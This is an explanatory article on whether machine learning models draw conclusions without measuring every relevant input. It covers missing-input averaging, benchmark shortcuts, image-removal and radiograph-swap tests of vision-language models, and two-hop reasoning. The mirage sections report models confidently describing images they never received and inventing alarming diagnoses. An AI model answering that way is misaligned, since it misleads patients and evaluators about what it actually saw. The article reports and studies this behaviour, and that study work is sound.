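# Whether machine learning systems make inferences without measuring every relevant input

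## What it means to infer without measuring an input

An inference is a conclusion about something unobserved, drawn from something observed. A doctor makes one when she diagnoses an infection from a blood test. Machine learning systems, which are computer programs that learn their rules from examples, make inferences when they sort email or name the object in a photograph. A common claim is that a machine must compute such a conclusion from every relevant variable, while human intuition can skip some and still get the answer right. *Intuition in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a version of this claim. It contrasts AI systems that recalculate everything with experts who reach similar answers using far less effort.

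The claim that machine learning systems make inferences without measuring every relevant input covers several ways of doing without a variable, and a system may be capable of one but not another. Telling them apart requires some idea of what a trained model is.

### Models and their inputs

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes numbers, called inputs, and calculates a number or a label from them. Each input is a measured quantity, such as a test result, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word. Psychologists who study human judgement call an input a cue. The function also contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how much each input counts and how the inputs are combined.

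Training sets a machine learning system's parameters. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter as an example. In the building phase, the filter learns patterns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. In the use phase, it classifies a new, unlabelled email by those patterns. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU law that the guidelines interpret, similarly distinguishes between training data, which are used to fit the parameters, and input data, which the system uses to produce an output.

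The European Commission reads "infer" in the Act as covering both deriving a model from data during training and deriving an output from an input. When a filter classifies a new email, it measures nothing about the thousands of emails in its training set, but its output depends on them. Anything a model substitutes for a missing input must come from training or from the people who designed the model.

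### Three ways of doing without

In the simplest case, the model never receives the input. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier shared by several doctors who choose different tests, so a value that one doctor supplies is missing for another's patients. Learned classifiers usually expect a value for every input, so the missing value has to be filled in.

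A model may also receive an input and give an answer that does not depend on it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the simple example f(x1, x2) = x1, a function that takes two numbers and returns the first. Even if the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so that x2 carries information about x1, changing x2 alone never changes the output. A neural network, which is a model made of layers of simple units that add up weighted numbers and pass on the result, can do the same thing less visibly. It may multiply every pixel of an image by some weight, but a weight can be zero, or two units can carry the same pixel forward with opposite signs, so that their contributions cancel. The network then does arithmetic on a pixel whose value has no effect on the output.

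An output can also depend on an input in some cases and not in others. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, whose output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. When the input is 2, a small change to it has no effect, but lowering it to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. For a particular case, it is therefore useful to know which inputs were enough to determine the answer. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) calls a set of inputs an abductive explanation if holding them at their values guarantees the same answer however the other inputs change, and if no smaller set drawn from the same inputs does so.

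Researchers can prove statements of this kind about working networks, usually in a weaker form that limits how far the other inputs may move. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that reads all 784 pixels of an image to recognise a handwritten digit. Holding about 114 pixels fixed, on average, guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same even if all the others varied at once, each by up to 0.05. That limit is small, and the proof does not cover larger changes, such as painting the other 670 pixels black. The average also excludes images for which the answer was guaranteed with no pixels held fixed.

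Such results can mislead because, as Boumazouza and colleagues note, two inputs can each be irrelevant when varied alone and critical when varied together. If an alarm sounds when either of two sensors fires, and both are firing, it keeps sounding when either one drops out, but this does not mean it ignores both.

The remaining case is an intermediate quantity, a value on the path from inputs to answer, which a model may compute or bypass. Suppose a program has to report whether the sum of two whole numbers is even. It can add them and look at the last digit, or it can check whether the numbers are both odd or both even, without adding them. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent when their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if they work differently inside. The two programs are equivalent in this sense, so comparing their outputs cannot show which one did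 the addition. A model can therefore use every input and still skip a quantity that a person working the problem on paper would have written down.

### When an input is relevant

The claim is about variables that "bear on" a conclusion, and probability theory can make that phrase exact. Write y for the thing to predict, x_S for the values of the inputs already known, and x_j for one further input. P(y | x_S) is the probability of y given the known values. Input x_j is relevant, given S, if for some values that can occur

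P(y | x_S, x_j) ≠ P(y | x_S).

Learning x_j would then change the best prediction.

Whether an input helps a prediction depends on which inputs the predictor already has. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives an example for which the definitions of relevance then in use produced odd results. It has five yes/no inputs, and the correct answer is yes when exactly one of the first two is yes. The fourth input is always the opposite of the second, and the fifth is always the opposite of the third. Every predictor needs the first input, which the paper calls strongly relevant. It also needs either the second or the fourth, but once it has one, the other adds nothing, so the paper calls these two weakly relevant. The third and fifth never help. Nobody could list "every relevant variable" for this problem without first saying which inputs are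 already available. The first input looks useless by itself, because the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no until the second or fourth is also known.

An input's relevance depends on the world the data come from, but a model can depend on an input that is irrelevant there. John and colleagues show that ID3, a program that learns to classify by testing one input at a time, can build a purely random input into its rule. This happened because ID3 wrongly started with an input that matches the correct answer 75% of the time. A model can also ignore an input that would have improved its predictions.

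### Averaging over what nobody measured

Suppose now that an input u is relevant and nobody has measured it. The probability of y given the known inputs is still perfectly well defined, and the law of total probability connects it to the predictions one would have made with u in hand:

P(y | x_S) = sum over u of P(y | x_S, u) P(u | x_S).

This is the average of the predictions for every value u might have, with each prediction weighted by how probable that value is given the known inputs. Khosravi and colleagues call it the expected prediction.

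A medical example shows what an inference does and does not lose when an input is not measured. One person in ten has a disease (a prevalence of 10%). Test A is positive for 90% of the ill (its sensitivity) and negative for 80% of the healthy (its specificity). Test B has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. The tests are independent given disease status, meaning that among the ill, and also among the healthy, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other.

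In a group of 1,000 people, 100 are ill. Test A is positive for 90 of them and for 180 of the 900 who are healthy. Of the 270 people who test positive, 90 are therefore ill, so the probability of disease after a positive result is 1/3. This probability becomes the starting point for test B, as *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* describes for sequential tests.

| Test B, after a positive A | People | Ill | Probability of disease |
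|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 99 | 81 | about 82% |
| Negative | 171 | 9 | about 5% |
| Not done | 270 | 90 | 1/3 |

A doctor without test B does not know whether her patient belongs in the first row or the second. But 99 of the 270 patients belong in the first and 171 in the second, and the weighted average of their disease rates, 82% and 5%, is again 1/3. Her inference is valid in the sense that if she tells many such patients their chance of disease is one in three, one in three of them will turn out to be ill. But it is less informative than an inference that uses test B. If she must answer yes or no, her best option is to call all 270 healthy, and she is wrong about 90 of them. With test B she would be wrong about 27, the 18 healthy people in the first row and the 9 ill people in the second.

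She doesn't have to carry out the sum, either. Someone with records of earlier patients could count how many of those with a positive A turned out to be ill, and get one in three without ever having heard of test B. A model trained without an input can learn P(y | x_S) in the same direct way. This helps because the explicit average is often too hard to compute. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard even for one of the simplest classifiers paired with one of the simplest descriptions of how inputs vary, so no known method stays fast in general as the number of inputs grows.

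The doctor should not make up a result for test B, even the likelier one. If she fills in "negative", she gets a prediction of 5% when the correct figure is 33%. Filling in the average value of a missing input is a common and less extreme approach, but it can also give the wrong prediction. Khosravi and colleagues show that it reproduces the expected prediction for a linear model whose inputs are independent of each other, but not for logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability. Filling in the average makes logistic regression overconfident when every possible value of the missing input would put the probability on the same side of one half. The prediction is too high if those probabilities are all above one half, and too low if they are all below it.

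Two assumptions in the example would need checking in any real clinic. The first is that the tests are independent. If B tended to repeat A's mistakes, a positive B would justify less confidence than 82%, and if B always repeated A's result, it would add nothing once A was known, however good it looked alone. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* treats independence as something to test before relying on such calculations. The figure of 1/3 does not depend on this assumption. The second assumption is about why B is missing. The derivation in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) requires that, once all the inputs are known, the pattern of missing ones has no further bearing on the outcome. If doctors order test B mainly for patients who look ill, and the model has no record of how patients looked, then the absence of a B result is itself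 evidence that a patient is healthier than the formula implies.

### Proxies and changed conditions

The weights in the average, P(u | x_S), carry the known inputs' information about the unknown one. Test B would be positive for 18% of the whole population, but for about 37% of people with a positive test A. A doctor who used 18% as the weight for a positive B would put the probability of disease at about 19%, which is far too low. Test A thus serves as a proxy for test B, a measured input that carries information about an unmeasured one because the two vary together. Here they do so because the disease affects both. *When Implicit Rules Fail*, a short forum post, gives a more everyday example in which neither a person nor a machine can count the peanuts under a bowl by looking, but either could work out the number from the peanuts' weight.

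A proxy works as long as it varies with the quantity it stands in for as it did in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it takes several forms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, where the inputs themselves look different. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also lists label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but each outcome still produces the same inputs as before.

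The two tests can illustrate label shift. Suppose they are moved from a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease to a screening programme where 1% do, and nothing else changes. Of 1,000 people, 9 ill people and 198 healthy people now test positive on A, so the true probability of disease after a positive A is about 4%. A model that learned "one in three" at the clinic greatly overestimates it. A model with both tests also overestimates the probability, because it learned 82% for two positives and the true figure has fallen to about 29%. The second test does not prevent the error, because the change is in the prevalence, which neither test measures. The prevalence is a prior, a probability assigned before seeing the case, and here it came from the training data.

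Judging a particular model involves several questions besides whether it measured every relevant input. Did its answer depend on the inputs it received? Which intermediate quantities did it compute, and which did it bypass? How many inputs did the prediction need? Where there were few examples, what assumptions, known as its inductive bias, did the model rely on instead? Is the rule it learned sound, or is it a shortcut that will fail when conditions change? Does the model detect a missing input, or does it answer as if nothing were wrong? Would a person with the same information have done better, perhaps by knowing what to ignore?

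## Testing whether a model used an input it was given

A model can score well on a task without an input that the task seems to require. One example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Adam Poliak and colleagues, trained models that read only the hypothesis, and these models did better than expected without the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), by Poliak's group, reports that such a model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets. The paper attributes this to statistical irregularities in the datasets, including in word choice. For instance, if people often wrote contradictions by adding "nobody" or "not",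 a model can learn to answer "contradiction" when those words appear.

Such a baseline tests a dataset. Its success shows that a model can do well without the premise, but a model trained on both sentences could get the same score and still have compared them. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models to find out how well a dataset's labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). To learn what a particular trained model does with an input, one has to change that input and see whether the answer changes.

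### Changing one input and keeping the rest

A tester changes one input to a question the model has already answered, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two answers. If the answer changes, it depended on that input. However, many language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers may change even when the inputs don't. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, set their models to pick the most likely word every time. Their test happened to repeat 88 questions with identical inputs. Six of the eight systems never changed an answer between repeats, one changed a single answer, and one changed four.

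Most of these tests examine vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. Suppose such a model correctly answers Yes when asked whether a chest radiograph shows pneumonia. The crudest test is input removal, which means deleting the radiograph and asking again to see what the model answers from the question alone. If it answers Yes again, it may have ignored the radiograph the first time, or it may have used the radiograph the first time and guessed Yes the second. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats it as a basic limit that researchers can't see from an answer given with an image whether the image mattered, and can only infer this by comparing answers with and without the image.

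Removing an image also makes the prompt unusual, so some researchers replace the image with noise or a blank picture. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) uses a plain grey image of the same size, which keeps the input in the usual format. But a grey rectangle is unlike the images a radiology model normally receives, so the answer may change because the input is strange rather than because evidence is missing. The same paper points out that a random photograph can add new evidence. If the question is whether there is a dog on the sofa, a random photograph without a dog makes "No" the correct answer.

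An input swap avoids some of this by using another ordinary radiograph. In a same-label swap, the second radiograph comes from another patient with pneumonia, so the right answer is still Yes. If the model switches to No, something other than the presence of pneumonia changed its answer. If it still answers Yes, it may have classified both radiographs correctly or used neither. An opposite-label swap is more informative. The second radiograph comes from a patient without pneumonia, so the right answer becomes No. If the model switches to No, it must have responded to a difference between the radiographs, though that difference could be a tube or another disease that often accompanies pneumonia. A model that ignores the image will still answer Yes, but so will one that uses the second radiograph and misclassifies it.

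Neither swap shows where in the image the evidence lies. To find out, researchers black out a region (occlusion), usually one that an expert has marked as containing the finding. They also need to black out a region of the same size elsewhere, to see how much a black rectangle itself disturbs the model. An unchanged answer again proves little, because the model may have had enough evidence outside the rectangle, as with the two-sensor alarm in the previous section.

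In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the researchers make a less disruptive change by editing one object out of a picture. They also measure the effect more finely than a comparison of final answers allows. Write p_k for the probability the model gives to answer k with the original picture and q_k for its probability with the edited one. The total variation distance is

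½ × sum over k of |p_k − q_k|,

which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. If the probability of Yes drops from 90% to 60%, the distance is 0.3, even though the answer is still Yes. The weak point is the editing. When the researchers checked 141 examples by hand, the edit and its description were correct in 124, so in about one case in eight the test itself was at fault.

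### Asking about images that are not there

In the Stanford University study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied removal to leading commercial models, namely versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and named the set Phantom-0. One asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. They sent each question without an image or any hint that one was missing, and GPT-5 then judged the responses. A response counted as a mirage, meaning a confident description of an image the model never received, unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, of a kind common in evaluations, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

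The judge checked whether a response admitted that the image was missing, so an answer from general knowledge that described no picture would also have counted as a mirage. Asadi and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding "Answer based on the image" to questions that also make sense without one, such as a question about the phase of the moon. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar mirage rates, from 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples, but its definition covers any confident answer without relevant visual evidence, which includes answers given with unrelated or blank pictures.

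Asadi and colleagues told Gemini-3-Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall, and the frequent ones included heart attacks and melanoma. Gemini-3-Pro made the same mistake as the doctor in the previous section who makes up a result for test B, but its made-up results tended to be alarming rather than a sensible average of what the image might have shown.

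Phantom-0 tests models without images, so it can't measure how much of their ordinary success comes from images. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks (published question sets for scoring models), once with the images and once without. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with images and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed.

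That ratio includes answers a model could get right by random guessing. MedXpertQA-MM, one of the six, has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, so random guessing scores about 20%. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of them correctly (43.9%) without images, against 65.5% with images. It kept 67% of its accuracy, but only 52% of its accuracy above chance. The distortion is worse on a yes-or-no benchmark, where a model that scores 70% with images and 50%, which is chance, without them still gets a mirage score of 71%.

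Asadi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. Some results from their later experiment do not fit this claim. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 correctly (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. These results are consistent with the general finding that models can answer many of the questions from text alone, but the newest Gemini model in the study apparently relied on images more than the stronger claim implies.

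Asadi and colleagues further trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest radiographs. They left out the radiographs. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On questions held back from training, it outperformed every leading commercial model in the comparison, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

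This experiment is another hypothesis-only baseline, in the setting to which Poliak's group had planned to extend the method. It exposes a flaw in ReXVQA, whose wording gives away many of the answers. It does not show that the commercial models ignored the radiographs, because the small model learned the benchmark's patterns from 100,000 examples and other models may have reached their answers differently. Nor does the comparison show that radiologists are worse at reading radiographs, because they had no such training in how ReXVQA phrases its questions.

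Earlier researchers had a simpler way to find questions that need no image. They told a model that the image was missing, asked it to guess, and discarded the questions it answered correctly. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1. On all three benchmarks, the model did worse when told to guess. In MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, silent removal gave higher accuracy in 23 subjects and guessing in 5. They suggest that a model told to guess uses a more cautious strategy, and that otherwise it uses hidden patterns in the questions. This explanation is speculative, and the added instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write out its reason, which may also have affected the results. Whatever the cause, asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the image.

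One remedy is a filter called B-Clean. Every model in the comparison first answers the questions without images. The filter removes each question that at least one model gets right, and the models are then scored, with images, on the remaining questions. This removed roughly three quarters of the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
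| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The filter itself lowers the second number in each cell, so that number doesn't measure the model's true visual ability. The filter removes questions that are easy for any reason, along with those that a model got right by luck, and leaves only questions that every model answered wrongly from the text alone. A model that ignored the images and repeated its text-only answers would score zero on these, so GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA still shows some response to the images, although it is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but after filtering they were only about five and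 ten questions apart, respectively.

Asadi and colleagues claim that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from skilled inference without the image. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is worthless, and they did not identify the mechanism behind mirages. They present B-Clean scores only as a way to compare models that went through the filter together.

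### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Removing an image does not show whether an answer given with the image depended on it. Lotfinia and colleagues addressed this by swapping images. They tested eight systems with publicly released parameters on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Five are vision-language models, two are text-only language models that serve as controls and receive the question without an image, and one, RAD-DINO, is a simple classifier that uses only the image. Of the questions, 1,852 ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present, and the rest ask whether a sentence from a medical report describes the radiograph correctly.

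The swap results cover only the questions about findings, and of those only the ones a system answered correctly with the original radiograph. Lotfinia and colleagues define two rates. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these correct answers that stay the same under a same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change under an opposite-label swap. They combine the two as

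swap specificity premium = OFR − (100 − UAR).

Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept 74.3% of its correct answers and changed the other 25.7% when the new radiograph had the same label, so the right answer was unchanged. It changed 48.4% when the new radiograph had the opposite label and the answer should have changed. Its premium, the difference between these two rates of change, is 22.7 percentage points.

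The premium also equals the percentage correct on the same-label radiographs plus the percentage correct on the opposite-label ones, minus 100. This is because an answer that stays the same under a same-label swap is correct for the new radiograph, and so is one that changes under an opposite-label swap. A perfect reader gets 100, while a system that never changes its answer gets 0 (100 + 0 − 100), as does one that tosses a coin (50 + 50 − 100).

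| System | UAR | OFR | Premium | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
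| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 43.3 |

(Gemma-4-26B declined some questions, so its premium rests on slightly fewer cases than its two rates. Accuracy covers all the questions, and balanced accuracy those that need the radiograph, but RAD-DINO could answer only the questions about findings.)

The systems fall into three categories. The first four use the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, ignores it and answered Yes to every question, which puts it in the same category as the two controls that had no image. Lotfinia and colleagues call Mistral-Small-4-119B unstable because its answers change with the radiograph, but almost as often when the label stays the same as when it changes. The model depends on the image in the sense used in the previous section, but the image hardly improves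 its answers. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same categories when they repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from a different hospital's collection.

Even the systems that use the image kept about half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap made those answers wrong. Some of these errors must come from misreading the image. How much a system used the image also depended heavily on the finding, which a single verdict on whether a model uses radiographs would hide. The four systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed under 6% of those about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

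Accuracy alone would have hidden much more, because the finding is present in 1,102 of the 1,852 questions about findings, and LLaVA-Med-7B gets about 60% of them right by always answering Yes. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the percentage of present findings for which the model answers Yes and the percentage of absent findings for which it answers No. Always answering Yes scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so the balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

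MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only control that receives no images, answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. This habit gave it a score of 91.8% on a block of 452 questions in which every finding is present, higher than any of the vision-language models that use the image. It scored 46.4% on a mixed block of 1,400 questions, and its balanced accuracy on all the questions about findings was at chance. Over the whole set it still beat two of the five vision-language models. It declined to answer 251 of the questions about report sentences, and counting these as errors would lower its accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the radiograph, every system that uses the image beat it in balanced accuracy, Gemma-4-26B by 10.4 points.

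They also tried removing the image, a test that can mislead. When they replaced every radiograph with noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use the image answered No whenever they answered a question about a finding. A model that does this gets nothing right on the block where every finding is present, so it seems to depend entirely on the image. On the mixed block, where No is correct for 750 of the 1,400 questions, it gets 54% and seems to depend on the image much less. Accuracy after removal depends on the model's default answer and how often that answer is correct. This makes older results hard to interpret, including one that Lotfinia and colleagues cite, in which a blank picture lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 27.9% and that of three other models by 2.4% to 8.5%.

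The occlusion test ranked the systems differently from the swaps. Blacking out the region that radiologists had marked changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers but only 6.3% of RAD-DINO's, though RAD-DINO had the highest swap premium. For all four systems that used the image, the marked region mattered more than a region of the same size elsewhere, but for RAD-DINO and Qwen3-VL-32B the margin was small when the second region was in a comparable part of the chest. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a system overlooked the finding, because plenty of evidence may lie outside the marked region. Two radiologists who rated a sample of 120 marked regions judged that only 58 and 47 of them, respectively, covered the finding's main location. The radiologists' own answers also changed at very different rates under the mask, 38.4% for one and 13.3% for another.

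Two radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding present and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Those two radiologists and a third then read 80 harder cases in which the finding was always present. They scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it always answered Yes. A study that used only the second set could have concluded that the model outperformed radiologists, even though its answers did not depend on the images. The first comparison favored the radiologists, who saw the images at more than twice the resolution in each dimension.

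The swaps match radiographs only on the label in question, and two patients' radiographs differ in many other ways. One is the view, because portable machines, which staff often use for sicker patients, take the picture from front to back. On the questions where all the radiographs had the same view, the premium of the image users ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. The effect persists when the view is the same, but this test can't show whether a model responded to the disease or to something that tends to accompany it, which is the problem of shortcuts discussed in a later section. The categories are also specific to the versions of the systems tested and the way they were prompted. When Lotfinia and colleagues dropped the instruction to answer in one word, LLaVA-Med-7B mostly returned nothing.

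### Finding the cues in the text

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for what in the text could help models answer questions about images from text alone. They gave models different parts of 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets and averaged the accuracy over 13 configurations of models with public parameters.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
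| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

A random guess would be right about 22% of the time. Without the image, the models kept 86% of their full accuracy, or 79% of the part above chance, which is close to what Asadi and colleagues found for commercial models. But the total can't be split into a share due to the text and a share due to the image. The image adds 14 points when the model otherwise has only the answer options, but only 9 when it also has the question, because the question and the image carry some of the same information. The previous section's definition of a relevant input includes this dependence on what is already known.

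Even the answer options alone can help models choose correctly, partly because of their length. People who write exam questions often make the correct option longer and more specific than the others. Wang and colleagues took 306 questions with this pattern and lengthened one or two of the wrong options, leaving the image, the question and the correct option unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points, which alone could have meant only that the questions had become harder. But the models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the unchanged wrong options 2.87 points less often. The extra words may have made the lengthened options more plausible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. However, when they instead shortened the correct option and showed the models only the options, the models chose it 6.79 points less often.

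Even when each answer is equally common, a model may still be able to answer correctly without using the input. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) gives a model a medical image and asks it to choose between the true caption and a copy in which a randomly picked medical term replaces one of the originals. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. But most of the altered captions make no medical sense, and someone with medical knowledge could reject many of them without seeing the image, so a high score would not prove that a model had used the image. None of the four medical models that Limanond et al. tested reached the level they expected.

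Wang and colleagues also built a filtered set of 1,000 questions, called MedQA-MM like the paper. Accuracy without the image falls to 5.21% on this set. Random guessing would score far higher, so the figure mainly reflects how they chose the questions, as with B-Clean. Accuracy with everything supplied is only 26.59%, and the models do slightly better, at 28.47%, when they see the image and options without the question. Some of the questions may be faulty. In a sample of 70 errors, Wang and colleagues attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other cause. They say the set reduces shortcuts without eliminating them, and they too stress that their results don't mean models never use images.

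### Newer models

The commercial models in the Stanford study date from 2025, and Lotfinia and colleagues tested no commercial models, so the figures above may not hold for newer ones. Higher scores alone don't show whether newer models use the images. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reaches 80.2% on the MedXpertQA-MM questions it answered, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5. This is one of the benchmarks on which older models got 38% to 49% without any images, so the improvement could come from better reading of the images, better use of the text, or both.

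*MedRealMM* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that recent models use images when a question calls for them. It consists of real online consultations in Chinese, chosen because the pictures patients uploaded mattered to the doctor's reply. With text alone, the leading commercial models score between 23.2 and 35.1. Adding the pictures raises their scores by 14 to 20 points, and in some cases nearly doubles them. The few specialised medical models that accept images gain less than 6 points. The choice of cases in which the image matters probably explains much of the difference between this result and the Stanford one.

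*ChemArgus* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry problems with images, includes two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its text-only runs replace the images with written descriptions rather than simply removing them. GPT-5.6 Sol does better with the descriptions than with the images on all three reported scores (29.8, 35.6 and 36.5, against 23.2, 28.8 and 30.4). It also does better when a different model, Qwen3-VL, describes the images to it than when it receives them directly. Claude Opus 5 is less accurate with Qwen3-VL's descriptions, and its best score, 64.9, comes with the images themselves. The images seem to contain usable information that another model can extract but that GPT-5.6 Sol fails to use when it receives them directly.

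## Finding which intermediate quantities a model computes

Removing or swapping an input can show that a model's answer depended on it, but not how the model got from the input to the answer. For example, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" can be completed in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas, which the prompt never mentions, the bridge entity. A language model may represent Texas internally before it produces "Austin", or it may have learned from its training text that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to appear with "Austin" and answer without representing Texas.

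Both routes give the right answer here, but they would give different answers if Texas moved its capital to Houston and someone updated only that fact in the model. A model that goes through Texas would then answer "Houston", while a model with a direct link from Dallas to Austin would still answer "Austin".

A model can also write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, so that the intermediate quantity is visible in its output. When the model answers immediately, any intermediate quantity is harder to find because it exists only in the model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while processing the text.

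### Questions with no direct link to memorise

One way to rule out a direct link between a question's starting point and its answer is to ask questions for which the model can't have memorised that link, but this is hard with real facts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could correctly answer the United States just because she is American, without working out the year. Testers can discard questions whose starting point and answer appear together in the training text, and questions that a model gets right from only part of the wording. Outsiders can't do the first check on most commercial models, because the companies behind them don't publish the training text.

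*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that gave language models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, further training on made-up facts. The models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one. No earlier text could have connected the made-up fact to the answer, so the successes are good evidence that a model can take both steps of the inference internally.

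Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the cause of the failures by controlling all of their models' training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. The training text stated each of these facts separately. For one of two groups of people, it also contained two-step statements, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so nobody in the second group appeared in a two-step statement. The researchers then trained the models, which used the design of OpenAI's early GPT-2, to answer questions about three quarters of the first group.

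With the best mix of training text, GPT-2 answered 76% of two-step questions about the rest of the first group and 1% of those about the second group. It still answered 82% of one-step questions about the second group, so it had not forgotten them. Adding only two-step statements that always named the intermediate friend did not help with either group. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. If so, a model can answer most two-step questions about people who appear often enough in its training text without having a general method for answering them.

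The largest model in this experiment had 774 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models. Karmim and colleagues argue that more parameters can't make up for a lack of practice at combining facts. They leave open whether ordinary text provides that practice. Such text often mentions related facts together, which might explain why real facts are easier to combine than invented ones.

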